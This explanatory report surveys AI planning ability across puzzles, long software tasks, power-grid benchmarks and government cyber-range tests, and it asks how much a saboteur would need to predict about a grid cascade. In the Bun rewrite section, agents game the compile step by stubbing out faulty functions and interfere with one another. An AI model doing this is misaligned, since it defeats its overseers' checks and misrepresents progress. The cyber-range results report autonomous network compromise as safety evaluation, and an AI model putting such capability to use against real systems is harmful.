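An agent that knows what each of its actions does still has to put them in an order that reaches its goal. Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. In classical planning, a *state* is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. An *action* has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A *goal* is a set of facts that should be true at the end. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last action, which a program can check.

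The standard toy example is Blocksworld, where a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. It has four actions:

| Action | What must be true first | What the action makes true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y |
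| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |

In one simple planning problem, block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The solution takes two steps, which are to pick up B and stack it on C. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, gave this problem to Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model from Google. Its plan was to pick up C, stack C on A, stack B on C and stack A on B. The first step fails because "pick up" applies only to blocks on the table, and C is on A, so it has to be unstacked instead. Even with that corrected, the third step fails because the plan never picks up B. Each step sounds normal, and the mistakes only show up if one keeps track of where the blocks are.

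### Two claims that models can't plan

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench, a set of planning tests that includes Blocksworld, and early language models did badly on it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains that Blocksworld was hard for them because a valid plan requires keeping a consistent picture of the blocks over many dependent steps. Kambhampati concluded that a language model can't plan unaided, though it can suggest plans for a separate program to check. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) points out that PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks are small, with at most five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps.

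Researchers at Apple made a similar argument about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. N disks take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts, they also wrote less when a puzzle was too large for them, although one would expect harder puzzles to take more work.

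*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, got the first 22 moves of a seven-disk puzzle right and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. Its output continued for another 40 moves and ended with the claim that all the disks had arrived, after about half the moves the puzzle needs.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the next move, so even a long solution needs almost no search. In a preliminary test described in the comment, several models of the time mostly succeeded in writing a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. This shows that they knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could follow it for thousands of moves without a mistake. An agent that can run code only needs to know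 the method. But many problems have no such method, and in others each move depends on the result of the last one.

Some critics blamed the failures on chance, because language models normally choose each token partly at random. Apple's researchers ran one model, DeepSeek-R1, without randomness, and it still failed at eight disks. With randomness, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and no nine-disk ones. The test without randomness answers these critics well, but longer solutions also give a model more chances to make an ordinary mistake. A system that gets each move right 99.3% of the time and never repairs an error would solve about 17% of eight-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk ones. The sharp drop therefore doesn't prove that reasoning fails at a certain puzzle size. Apple has better evidence in the models' failures on much shorter puzzles, including a river crossing that takes only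 11 moves.

### From no solved tasks to 245

Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models 360 freshly generated tasks from eight areas, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models couldn't use tools, and a program checked every plan. The study compared them with classical planners, programs that search systematically for a valid sequence of actions. The planners had 30 minutes per task. A second version of the tasks replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so "pick up" might become something like "xq7".

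| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

This refutes the claim that language models can't plan unaided, at least for the kind of task the claim was based on. Some of the plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. But some of these tasks were easier than the length of their plans suggests. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which takes many steps but little comparison of alternatives. It did much worse on Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles, solving 16 of 45 tasks while one classical planner solved 34.

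The results with random names give Kambhampati's retrieval explanation some support, since names make no difference to a planner that works only from preconditions and effects. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a larger effect on Blocksworld. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40% as more of the terms were renamed, although the problems and their solutions stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss was only about 6%. It recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the random names, so memory may have helped there. But in the four kinds it never recognised, it still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the normal names.

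Armony and colleagues got much worse results from newer models. On tasks about scheduling satellite observations, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced a valid plan only 39% of the time. Yet 97% of GPT-6 Sol's plans broke no rule, so most of its failed plans ran from start to finish without achieving the goal. Someone who checked only whether each step was possible would have approved them.

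The way researchers pose the problem probably explains much of the difference. Corrêa and colleagues described every task in a formal planning language and added examples and a list of common mistakes. Armony and colleagues used a formal description in only one of their four prompts. That prompt produced valid satellite plans 57% of the time, compared with 3% to 17% for the prompts in ordinary English. These averages include weak models and exclude attempts that gave no usable plan, about a third across the whole study, so the exact percentages mean little. But the pattern suggests that the best models plan well once somebody has listed all the relevant facts, actions and preconditions, though few problems outside a test come with such a list.

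### Tasks that take people hours

Most work is not a puzzle with a known set of moves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the research organisation updates as it tests new systems, measures performance on more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. Skilled people first do most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the task takes a person. In simplified form the curve is

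P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human working time and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
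| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). They may be somewhat too high for the newer models, because a statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had raised recent estimates by up to about a fifth.

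A 50% horizon overstates the length of plan a model can reliably complete. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, before the correction, was about 14.5 hours at 50% reliability but only about one hour at 80%. Extending the same curve to 95% would give about three minutes, though this is only an illustration. METR considers very high reliability hard to measure with its tasks, because it would need many more of them and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

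Measurements at the top of the scale are uncertain too, and METR warns that those above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The January update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still few for telling very capable models apart. The result of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview therefore means that the model reached the limit of what these tasks can reliably measure. METR's tracker listed no newer model in August. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but didn't consider them robust.

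METR also calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work. They come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result, and agents do worse on messier tasks or when people judge their work as a whole. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knows it well would often be faster. AISI estimates separate horizons for cyber tasks, but neither organisation's figures measure how long a plan an agent could carry through on a physical system.

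### Small errors in long chains

Small errors add up over a long plan, as the earlier example of a 40-step job showed, so time horizons can grow quickly even if a model's accuracy on each step improves only a little. A model that is 95% accurate per step completes a 32-step job 19% of the time, and one that is 99% accurate completes it 72% of the time. The longest job with at least an even chance of success grows about fivefold, from 13 steps to 68, but someone who measured only single steps would see an improvement of four percentage points.

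Fixing errors can make up the same difference, as long as the checking doesn't introduce new ones. A system that gets 95% of steps right and fixes four out of five errors also completes the 32-step job 72% of the time. But if it mistakes 2% of the correct steps for errors and spoils them, the success rate falls to about 39%.

Real errors also cluster, which this arithmetic doesn't account for. METR found that on tasks that take a person between one and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps with the mixed group but not with a task that contains a step the model can't do, and a long plan is more likely to contain such a step.

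### A million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a popular tool for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices, with up to about 64 copies of the model working at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

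Sumner supplied much of the overall plan. He decided to translate everything at once and to stay close to the original structure. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each task, one copy of the model wrote code and two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasons for them, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

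None of the code worked at first. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies of the model used these as their to-do list. Then they worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner also had to intervene when the models went wrong. Early on, some copies ran commands that interfered with the others' work. Later, when their task was to get the code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which removed the errors without solving the problem. Each time, Sumner changed the instructions and let the work continue.

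The finished version passed every test on all the platforms, but this showed only that it worked in the situations the tests covered. It still had 19 new faults, all since fixed. In one, an operation the program needed was inside a check that runs only in development versions, so it was missing from the released one.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so he has an interest in the result. However, the software is in use, and Willison (2026), a developer outside the company, found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The case is strong evidence that agents can carry out a very large job when an engineer divides it up and supervises the work, but weaker evidence that they can plan such a job, because the old program already specified what every part of the new one should do.

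### Two papers that didn't work out

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a specification. They took the central questions of two papers that were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The original authors then graded the agent's papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

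The agents did all the technical work, including reading the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their failures were in planning and revising the project. In one run, the agent had to work out how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on weak experiments. With 110 hours left, it never tried a fundamentally different approach and instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

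The agents' main failure was in fixing problems, not noticing them. Another copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance, and its criticisms included many that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In terms of the 32-step job, they detected many errors but repaired few of the important ones, because that would have meant starting again.

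Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, most of the same failures occurred again, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Several of the researchers have publicly doubted that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly, and they warn that these doubts could affect how they interpret the results. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

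### Why software is the easier case

The Bun and research projects both took days and used capable agents, but only the Bun agents could quickly find out whether each piece of work was right. A compiler error gives a file and a line, and a failed test shows what went wrong. The research agents had no comparable test for whether they had answered a question well. They could get opinions, but these came with dozens of minor complaints and no indication of which one mattered most.

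Mistakes in software are also easy to recover from. During the Bun project, the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and the work resumed afterwards. Agents could work on four separate copies of the code at once, and earlier versions remained available if a change went wrong. With most physical systems, there is only one copy. A builder who pours a foundation in the wrong place can't simply return the site to its earlier state, and may not discover the mistake until the walls go up.

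A good simulator can give a physical problem some of these advantages, and some physical work is easy to check along the way. But repair helps less when steps are irreversible. In the 32-step job, repair raised the success rate from 19% to 72%. If eight of the steps can't be undone, any error in them is final and the rate drops to 52%. If none of the steps can be undone, it returns to 19%. A planner needs to predict the result of an irreversible step before taking it, and an agent's record in software is weak evidence of how well it would do that.

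## What makes a power grid hard to reason about, and how do models do on it?

The effect of an event on a power grid depends on the state of the whole grid at that moment, so general knowledge about grids often isn't enough to predict what will happen. Engineers use simulators to answer such questions, and researchers have recently begun testing language models on the same kinds of questions, with and without simulators as tools.

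### Balance, voltage and protection

A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Most large power stations contain heavy rotating machines that turn in step and make the current alternate 50 times a second in Europe and 60 times in North America. If customers draw more power than the stations produce, the difference comes out of the energy stored in these machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If the stations produce too much, the frequency rises.

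A textbook formula gives the initial speed of the change:

rate of change = f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall as a share of the running machines' capacity, and H is how many seconds the machines could supply their full output from stored energy alone. With a normal frequency of 50 Hz, a shortfall of 5% and an H of 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 Hz after four seconds, whereas it normally stays within a small fraction of a hertz of 50. People can't react that fast, so other power stations raise their output automatically. If that isn't enough, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied.

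Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure that drives the current. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing any net work. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators usually have to fix a region's voltage problems with equipment nearby. Voltage that is too high can be as dangerous as voltage that is too low.

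Protection devices disconnect a line or generator when its current, voltage or frequency leaves the safe range. This prevents fires and damage, but the devices mostly respond to local conditions, and disconnecting one line shifts its power onto others, which can then overload and disconnect too. The grid can collapse in such a cascading failure even if every device works as designed.

Equipment fails regularly, so operators must run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generating unit. Engineers call this rule N−1, because a grid with N elements has to keep working with N−1. After a loss, operators adjust the grid until it can survive another.

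### Three lines into a city

Suppose three lines, each rated 100 MW, share a city's load equally. When the city uses 180 MW, each line carries 60 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, which is safe.

When the city uses 240 MW, each line carries 80 MW, which is within its 100 MW rating. But if one line fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each. If the overload lasts, a protection device disconnects one of them, the last line can't carry 240 MW, and the city loses power. The N−1 rule therefore limits the three lines to 200 MW in total, although together they could carry 300 MW.

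The same event is harmless in one state and causes a blackout in the other. Suppose the city uses less than 200 MW on 99 days out of 100. The records will then show many line failures without consequences, and a system that predicts from this pattern will be right on those 99 days and wrong on the day of the blackout. A causal model gets all 100 days right, and here it only has to divide the load by two.

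Operators also affect the outcome. On the 240 MW day, a routine calculation would show them that the grid couldn't survive the loss of a line. They could ask a power station inside the city to produce 40 MW, which would cut the load on the lines to 200 MW. Even after a failure they may have time to act, because lines can usually carry a moderate overload for some minutes.

Real grids are far larger, and their lines form a mesh, so losing one line changes the flow on many others. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single losses, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three.

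### Two blackouts and their inquiries

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US and Canadian task force published an interim report after three months and its final report after nearly eight. Trees had grown into power lines, and the alarm software in a control room had failed without the operators noticing. The operators therefore didn't know how weak their part of the grid had become, and the regional organisation that should have helped them didn't have clear information about it either. The task force also found that the power company hadn't studied its system well enough.

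The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off all of continental Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, had a panel of 45 experts from grid operators and regulators investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), the panel used extensive data to reconstruct what happened and published its account after five months. It turned to the root causes only after that, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). The final report came out in March 2026, nearly 11 months after the blackout. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the report is 472 pages long and the cascade lasted about 90 seconds.

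The panel concluded that many factors had interacted. ENTSO-E (2026) lists oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in voltage regulation practices, rapid drops in output, generator disconnections, and uneven abilities to stabilise the grid. Digital Substation called it a systemic failure of voltage management, while The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) emphasised that there was no single cause. These descriptions are compatible. In the earlier example of the box, the red lamp needed two switches, so either one could have kept it off, but neither could light it alone.

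These inquiries are some evidence that cascades are hard to reason about, since even experts with the records took months to explain what happened. But the time overstates the difficulty, because investigators also have to collect records from many companies and agree on a text. They also try to explain every important step, while a forecaster might only need to see that the grid was in danger. Operators on duty are in a worse position than investigators. In 2003 they lacked a clear picture of their own grid, and in 2025 they had only about 90 seconds once the cascade began.

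### Power-system questions without tools

Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026), in *PS-HalluBench*, tested ten language models on 200 hand-written questions about power systems. The models couldn't run code or use a simulator. Overall, 39% of their answers were right, but this average includes several small models. The best and newest, GPT-5.4, got 73.5%:

| Kind of question | All ten models | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 |
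| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculating quantities or finding the best option | 31% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Saying what is connected to what | 30% | 52.5% | 70% |
| Finding which equipment exceeds its limits | 22% | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| Recognising whether an assumption is false | 55% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Recognising whether there is enough information | 59% | 82.5% | 87.5% |

The questions about limits most resemble the problem of the three lines. They describe a small network, sometimes after an outage, and the model has to name every component outside its limits. One missed component or false alarm makes the whole answer wrong. GPT-5.4 failed more than a third of these questions, but it did nearly twice as well as GPT-5.1, so newer models may do much better than GPT-5.4.

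One question about missing information describes a line without losses that has a slightly higher voltage at one end than at the other, and asks which way the power flows. On such a line, the direction depends on the timing of the alternating voltages at the two ends, which the question doesn't give, so it can't be answered. It's easy to assume instead that power flows from the higher voltage to the lower. Across all ten models, 78% of answers to answerable questions in this category were right, but only 41% of answers to unanswerable ones were. The instructions didn't encourage the models to decline, which may have lowered the second figure. Most models in CausalDS had a similar weakness, though GPT-6 Astra largely didn't.

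### Agents that do engineering work

Engineers don't normally do these calculations in their heads, so tests of agents with tools are more relevant to what the models could do in practice. *GridMind* (2025) describes an early prototype in which language models call existing grid-analysis programs in response to ordinary requests. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate project, presents an agent that studies whether a grid can take a new connection. The agent can use up to five tools in a row without further instructions. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) identifies at least five such systems. Some only advise a human operator, and most of those that run simulations run them one at a time.

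Most of these projects leave the physics to the simulator. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026), for example, connects agents to PSS/E, a widely used commercial simulator. Engineers write down the procedures, required inputs and checks for each kind of study, and the agents follow them, so the language model doesn't have to work out this expert knowledge by itself.

On small, well-defined problems, the best agents make few mistakes. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 kinds of task, from calculating currents to scheduling generators. The agents could write and run code, and a program checked their answers. GPT-5.5 scored 0.973 out of 1 on the published tasks and 0.995 on newly generated versions. In one case, the program rejected an answer that three different agents had given, and Trashchenkov found that the error was in the program.

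Cheaper models did worse. Their mistakes included a current a thousand times too small and schedules that broke the storage equipment's limits. Scores also depended heavily on the harness, with GLM-4.6 scoring 0.78 in one and 0.44 in another. Even the hardest of these tasks covered networks of only a few nodes, and none required professional software.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with professional simulators, which calculate how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. In one task, the agent had to repair a computer model of a solar plant, which initially failed all eight quality tests, by changing four settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 fixed it in all ten attempts, usually with a single change, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 fixed it in nine. In another task, agents had to rank disturbances by severity, simulate the worst and evaluate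 countermeasures. The larger commercial models finished every stage within the rules in 90–100% of runs, but this completion rate doesn't measure whether their rankings were right.

Agents do worse when they have to combine evidence about many parts of a system. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about two years of artificial records for 761 grid devices. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 85% and 89% on the two kinds of question about a single device, but only 49% on questions that compared several devices. The next best model got 13% on these.

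The models also had trouble using the records they found. On the comparison questions, Kimi K3 retrieved about two thirds of the evidence it needed, but only 3% of its answers were completely right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 74% of the individual parts of these answers right, so many of its wrong answers were partly correct. Models had at most five minutes and 50 tool calls per question, and some might do better with more time. These questions are about the condition of equipment, not how a grid responds to a failure, but reasoning about a whole grid also requires combining many such facts without confusing them.

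### Can a simulator supply the missing causal model?

A language model may not need its own causal model of a grid if it can use a simulator that contains one. A power-flow simulator can remove a line, leave the other equations unchanged and calculate the new flows, which is the kind of intervention Pearl's do-operator describes. The language model then only has to choose what to simulate and interpret the result.

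Chowdhury and colleagues tested this division of labour by asking GPT-5.4 to choose the best places for small generators on a local network. Without a simulator, the model found the best choice in 20% of 40 cases. With ten simulator runs per case, it succeeded in 42.5% of cases when it had to choose all ten options at once, and in 70% when it could look at the results after every two runs. Random choices with the same number of runs succeeded in 23%, and a simple rule of thumb in 55%.

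Even with a simulator, an agent has to choose which cases to check. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) includes a pilot test in which agents looked for the most severe double outages on a small standard test grid, but could check only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average, with large differences between runs. Random choices found 8%, and a simple conventional script that an engineer could have given the model found 52%. The limit of 80 made the task artificially hard, because a computer can check all 1,035 pairs on such a small grid, but similar limits do apply on large grids with slow, detailed simulations.

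The bigger problem is data, because a simulator with the right equations can still miss an overload if one number in its data is wrong. Suppose one of the three lines into the city conducts twice as well as each of the others. At 180 MW, it carries 90 MW and the others carry 45 MW each. If one of the weaker lines fails, the power divides two to one, which overloads the better line with 120 MW. A simulator that treats the lines as equal predicts a safe 90 MW on each of the two that remain.

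Language models can't reliably fill in such data from memory. Thirty of Chowdhury and colleagues' questions required knowing the layout of standard test networks that engineers have used in publications for decades. GPT-5.4 got 19 right, and 29 when given the correct layout. Information on real grids is much harder to get. Wang and colleagues made artificial records because real operational data are confidential. Outsiders would also need to know the grid's current state, which changes through the day. An insider or a government might have much better data, but then they would be making the crucial contribution, not the AI system.

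Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) write in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that AI models need tuning to the environment where a utility will use them, and that suppliers must work closely with experts on the system to do this. An outsider couldn't easily get that help or compare the simulator's predictions with the grid's behaviour.

The simulator also has to include the right physics. Mylonas and colleagues used a simplified method that calculates flows on lines but leaves out voltage limits and reactive power. It therefore couldn't have predicted the Iberian blackout, in which voltage control was a key factor. More detailed simulators include both but need more data, and their results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues note that such a simulation may fail because of a real instability, a numerical problem or a wrong setting in the computer model. An AI system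 that can't tell these apart could mistake an error in its own data for a weakness in the grid.

### What faster simulation adds

Researchers are also making the simulations much faster. A model from the US Argonne National Laboratory reportedly computes permutations of the grid 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that Department of Energy officials credit AI with helping to find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. The speedup figure is hard to judge without knowing which calculations it compares, and it doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

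If the figure is right, a system that is 4,000 times faster can consider only about one more simultaneous loss in the same time on the grid with 10,000 elements. That grid has about 5,000 times as many pairs of losses as single losses, and about 3,300 times as many groups of three as pairs. Considering one more loss is very useful to operators, who want to know about dangerous combinations in advance, but a long cascade can involve many more.

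Another project, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to run a billion simulations a day to study what happens when new customers connect to the grid, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*. At that speed, checking every group of three losses on the grid with 10,000 elements would take 167 days. The three-year project depends on utilities for real operational data and knowledge of their systems, so for now faster simulation mainly helps the organisations that already have such data.

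### How much of a cascade does a saboteur have to predict?

A saboteur doesn't need to understand a cascade as well as the investigators who explain it afterwards. In the three-line example, someone who knows that the city is using 240 MW can predict the blackout without knowing which of the two remaining lines will disconnect first, so a mistake about that kind of detail wouldn't matter. Nobody planned the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, so someone who understood very little could in principle start a large one by luck.

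This argument is convincing for a local outage, because the plan might only have to predict the first effect, but it is much weaker for a wide-area blackout. Grid operators design their systems so that a disturbance stops before it spreads far, and whether it does depends on the state of the grid at each stage. Errors add up over these stages, as in any long plan. If they are independent, a planner who is right about each stage 80% of the time would predict all ten stages of a cascade only about 11% of the time. The planner might not need to get every stage right, because different paths can lead to the same collapse. But a wrong prediction can also mean that the cascade ends early and leaves a much smaller outage, and a planner who can't predict whether this will happen is relying on chance.

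Researchers are trying to predict from a cascade's early stages how severe it will become. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) combines language models with networks that represent the layout of a grid. It trains them on a standard 118-node test grid and tests them on a larger one, which helps show whether such predictions carry over to an unfamiliar grid. But test grids are small compared with national ones, and researchers know their layouts exactly.

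Planning a lasting blackout also requires predicting how quickly people can restore the grid. Spain and Portugal lost all their power in 2025, but Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. So even a correct prediction of a complete collapse would not show that the blackout would last for days, let alone for the week in GovAI's largest scenario. A power-flow simulator can't predict restoration time by itself, because it models the equipment but not the decisions engineers make while restoring power.

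## What have tests on simulated industrial and company networks found?

To change anything on a grid, attackers have to reach the computers that control it, usually by getting through a company's office network first. Researchers use cyber ranges to test how well AI systems can do this. Scores rose very quickly in 2026, but the ranges imitate companies and industrial sites, not whole power grids.

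### Three ranges in eight months

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two ranges. The Last Ones is a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise completely, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Cooling Tower has only seven steps but includes an industrial control system. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) added a third range, Zero Energy.

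| Range | Tested | Model | Runs that reached the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
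| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April it completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The seven incomplete runs therefore averaged about 18 steps. Results were still improving when the model reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expects that a higher limit would have raised the score.

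The failure on Cooling Tower in April is weak evidence of how well the model handles industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The three successes in May are more informative, since an agent can't finish the range without completing the industrial part. They are also better evidence of progress than the rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones, which could be luck. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals over ten attempts each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

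The designers of both these ranges planted a chain of weaknesses, so a route exists for a patient agent to find. Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, has no planted route. It has separate parts for office work, administration and research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research part and, according to Help Net Security, were given only this objective. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

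GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that solved the range 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of achieving that.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI had only two ranges in May, too few to show a trend, so it estimates cyber time horizons from a larger set of self-contained tasks. In each, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used their estimates for the rest. AISI measures its horizons at 80% reliability, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

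In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, nearly a threefold increase per year. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, nearly a sixfold increase per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May, it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the beginning of a faster trend.

By then the tasks had become too easy to show at what length the best models start to fail, a problem METR has also had. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it always solved the sixth as well when AISI lifted the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. That limit is a fortieth of the budget for the ranges. AISI keeps it low so that it can still compare models, but the low limit understates what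 they can do.

Success at separate tasks also doesn't show that a model can combine them. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which test one skill at a time, but it finished The Last Ones only three times in ten. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports a wider gap. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's individual network attack challenges and 85% on finding and exploiting software weaknesses, but it never solved Zero Energy.

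### Why hypotheses and experiments matter

AISI's account of how the two Astra models solved Zero Energy bears directly on causal reasoning. In its technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, AISI wrote that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined their findings about different systems, making or fixing tools as they went. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges.

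An experiment is an intervention, such as putting switch C up to find out whether it controls the red lamp. A system that only continued familiar patterns would have no reason to choose an action in order to learn from the result.

Zero Energy had no planted route, and nobody knew of a way through its network, so no training text could have described one. This rules out the simplest version of Kambhampati's retrieval explanation, in which the model recalls a complete solution. The models could still have recalled the pieces, because the network ran ordinary commercial software that many manuals and articles describe. But combining known facts into a new way to reach a goal is a large part of planning.

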